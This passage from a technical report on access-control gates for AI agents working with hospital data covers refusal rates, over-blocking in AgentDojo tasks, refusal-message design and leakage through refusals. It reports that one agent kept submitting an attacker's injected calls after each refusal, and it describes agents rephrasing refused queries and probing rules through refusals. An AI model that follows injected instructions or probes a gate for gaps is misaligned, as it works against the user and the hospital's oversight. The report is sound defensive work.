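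No method was best for every query, and the structure of the policy mattered more than the amount of data. DAPLab measured near-zero overhead for Passant using one simple policy on one table, so the hospital should time its own queries under its full set of rules before relying on that figure.

### Lawful work that a gate refuses

Besides affecting speed, FactGate limits which queries can run. It accepted 55% of its 40 model-written test queries and refused the other 18. Wu attributes 11 of these refusals to features the software doesn't have yet, six to operations that need new accounting rules and one to the model's own output. Common obstacles were division, OR conditions and left joins. FactGate accepted none of the 22 standard TPC-H queries and only two of 13 from another reporting benchmark.

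Because FactGate denies by default, it could refuse any of the 40 queries even if the query didn't ask for forbidden data. An agent can sometimes rephrase a refused query, for example by splitting an OR condition into two requests, but each attempt takes time. Wu's test counted only whether FactGate accepted a query, so an accepted query may still have given a wrong answer.

A gate can also understand a request perfectly and refuse it because its rule is too broad. Yu and colleagues measured this on the four parts of AgentDojo, with no attacks present:

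| Type of work | Tasks completed without the gate | With the gate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Travel | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Banking | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Office work | 87.5% | 65.0% |
| Slack messages | 90.5% | 14.3% |

The main rule allowed agents to send things only to recipients that the user had named, with an exception in banking for known payees. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, but the account number appeared only in the bill, so the gate blocked the payment just as it would have blocked a payment to an attacker. The rule also blocked most Slack tasks, because they often involve people, channels or links that the agent finds by reading. The hospital's export rule avoids this problem because it checks whether the hospital has approved a sink, regardless of who named it.

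Before switching a rule on, the hospital could replay a month of logged queries and have staff judge the ones that the gate would refuse. In the airline replay, the gate would have refused 5 of 6 bookings in successful runs, mainly because agents had relied on one confirmation for several changes. In live use, an agent can ask for another confirmation and carry on, so a replay can overstate how much work the gate would block.

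Refusals also affect security. Mangtani and colleagues report that users avoid the governed route when a workaround is faster. Meta therefore has software that responds to a refusal by searching for narrower access that would be enough for the task. It can grant that access automatically where policy permits, so the user doesn't have to file a request and wait for days.

### What to put in a refusal message

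NOMOS returns the name of the rule and an explanation drawn from the policy, while Millstone and colleagues' gateway returns only a general failure message or a notice that the request is pending. A detailed message is more useful to an honest agent. *Environment Steering* found that specific explanations turned a large loss of completed tasks into a small gain. But details can also disclose protected information or help an agent find a gap in the rules.

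The hospital can settle this by checking what the gate uses to decide each refusal. The message can't reveal anything about a patient if the gate uses only the query, the labels and the sink. If the decision depends on stored rows, the refusal itself reveals something about those rows.

| Reason | Suitable message | What to leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The query joins Clinical and Billing without a consent check | Name the two tables and suggest separate totals or a join to Consents | Nothing |
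| The sink isn't approved for Clinical data | Name the sink and the domain that it may not receive | Names of tables that the user may not know about |
| The write has no approval | State that finance must approve it and give the draft's number | Nothing |
| A patient hasn't consented | Attach the same notice to every query of this kind: "Some patients may be missing" | Whether this query lost any rows |
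| The user may not know that a table exists | "Table not found or not available" | Which of the two is true |

Without the notice about missing patients, an agent may treat the filtered data as complete, as Millstone and colleagues warn.

When FactGate refuses a query for exceeding its budget, the agent learns from the one-word refusal that the query would have touched more new facts than the budget had left. Wu counts each refusal as one bit of information and caps the number of requests, by default at 128 per task. Each delegated subtask has its own allowance, so an agent with ten approved subtasks could collect far more refusals. The response time may also reveal information, because FactGate runs a query before deciding whether to release the result.

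An agent may also keep trying after a clear explanation. In 11 of the Slack runs under attack, Llama 3.3 70B kept submitting the attacker's three calls after each refusal. The gate blocked them every time, but a gate with a gap in its rules might not have. After a few refusals on the same task, the hospital's gate should stop accepting new versions of the request and send it to a person with the full reason from its log.
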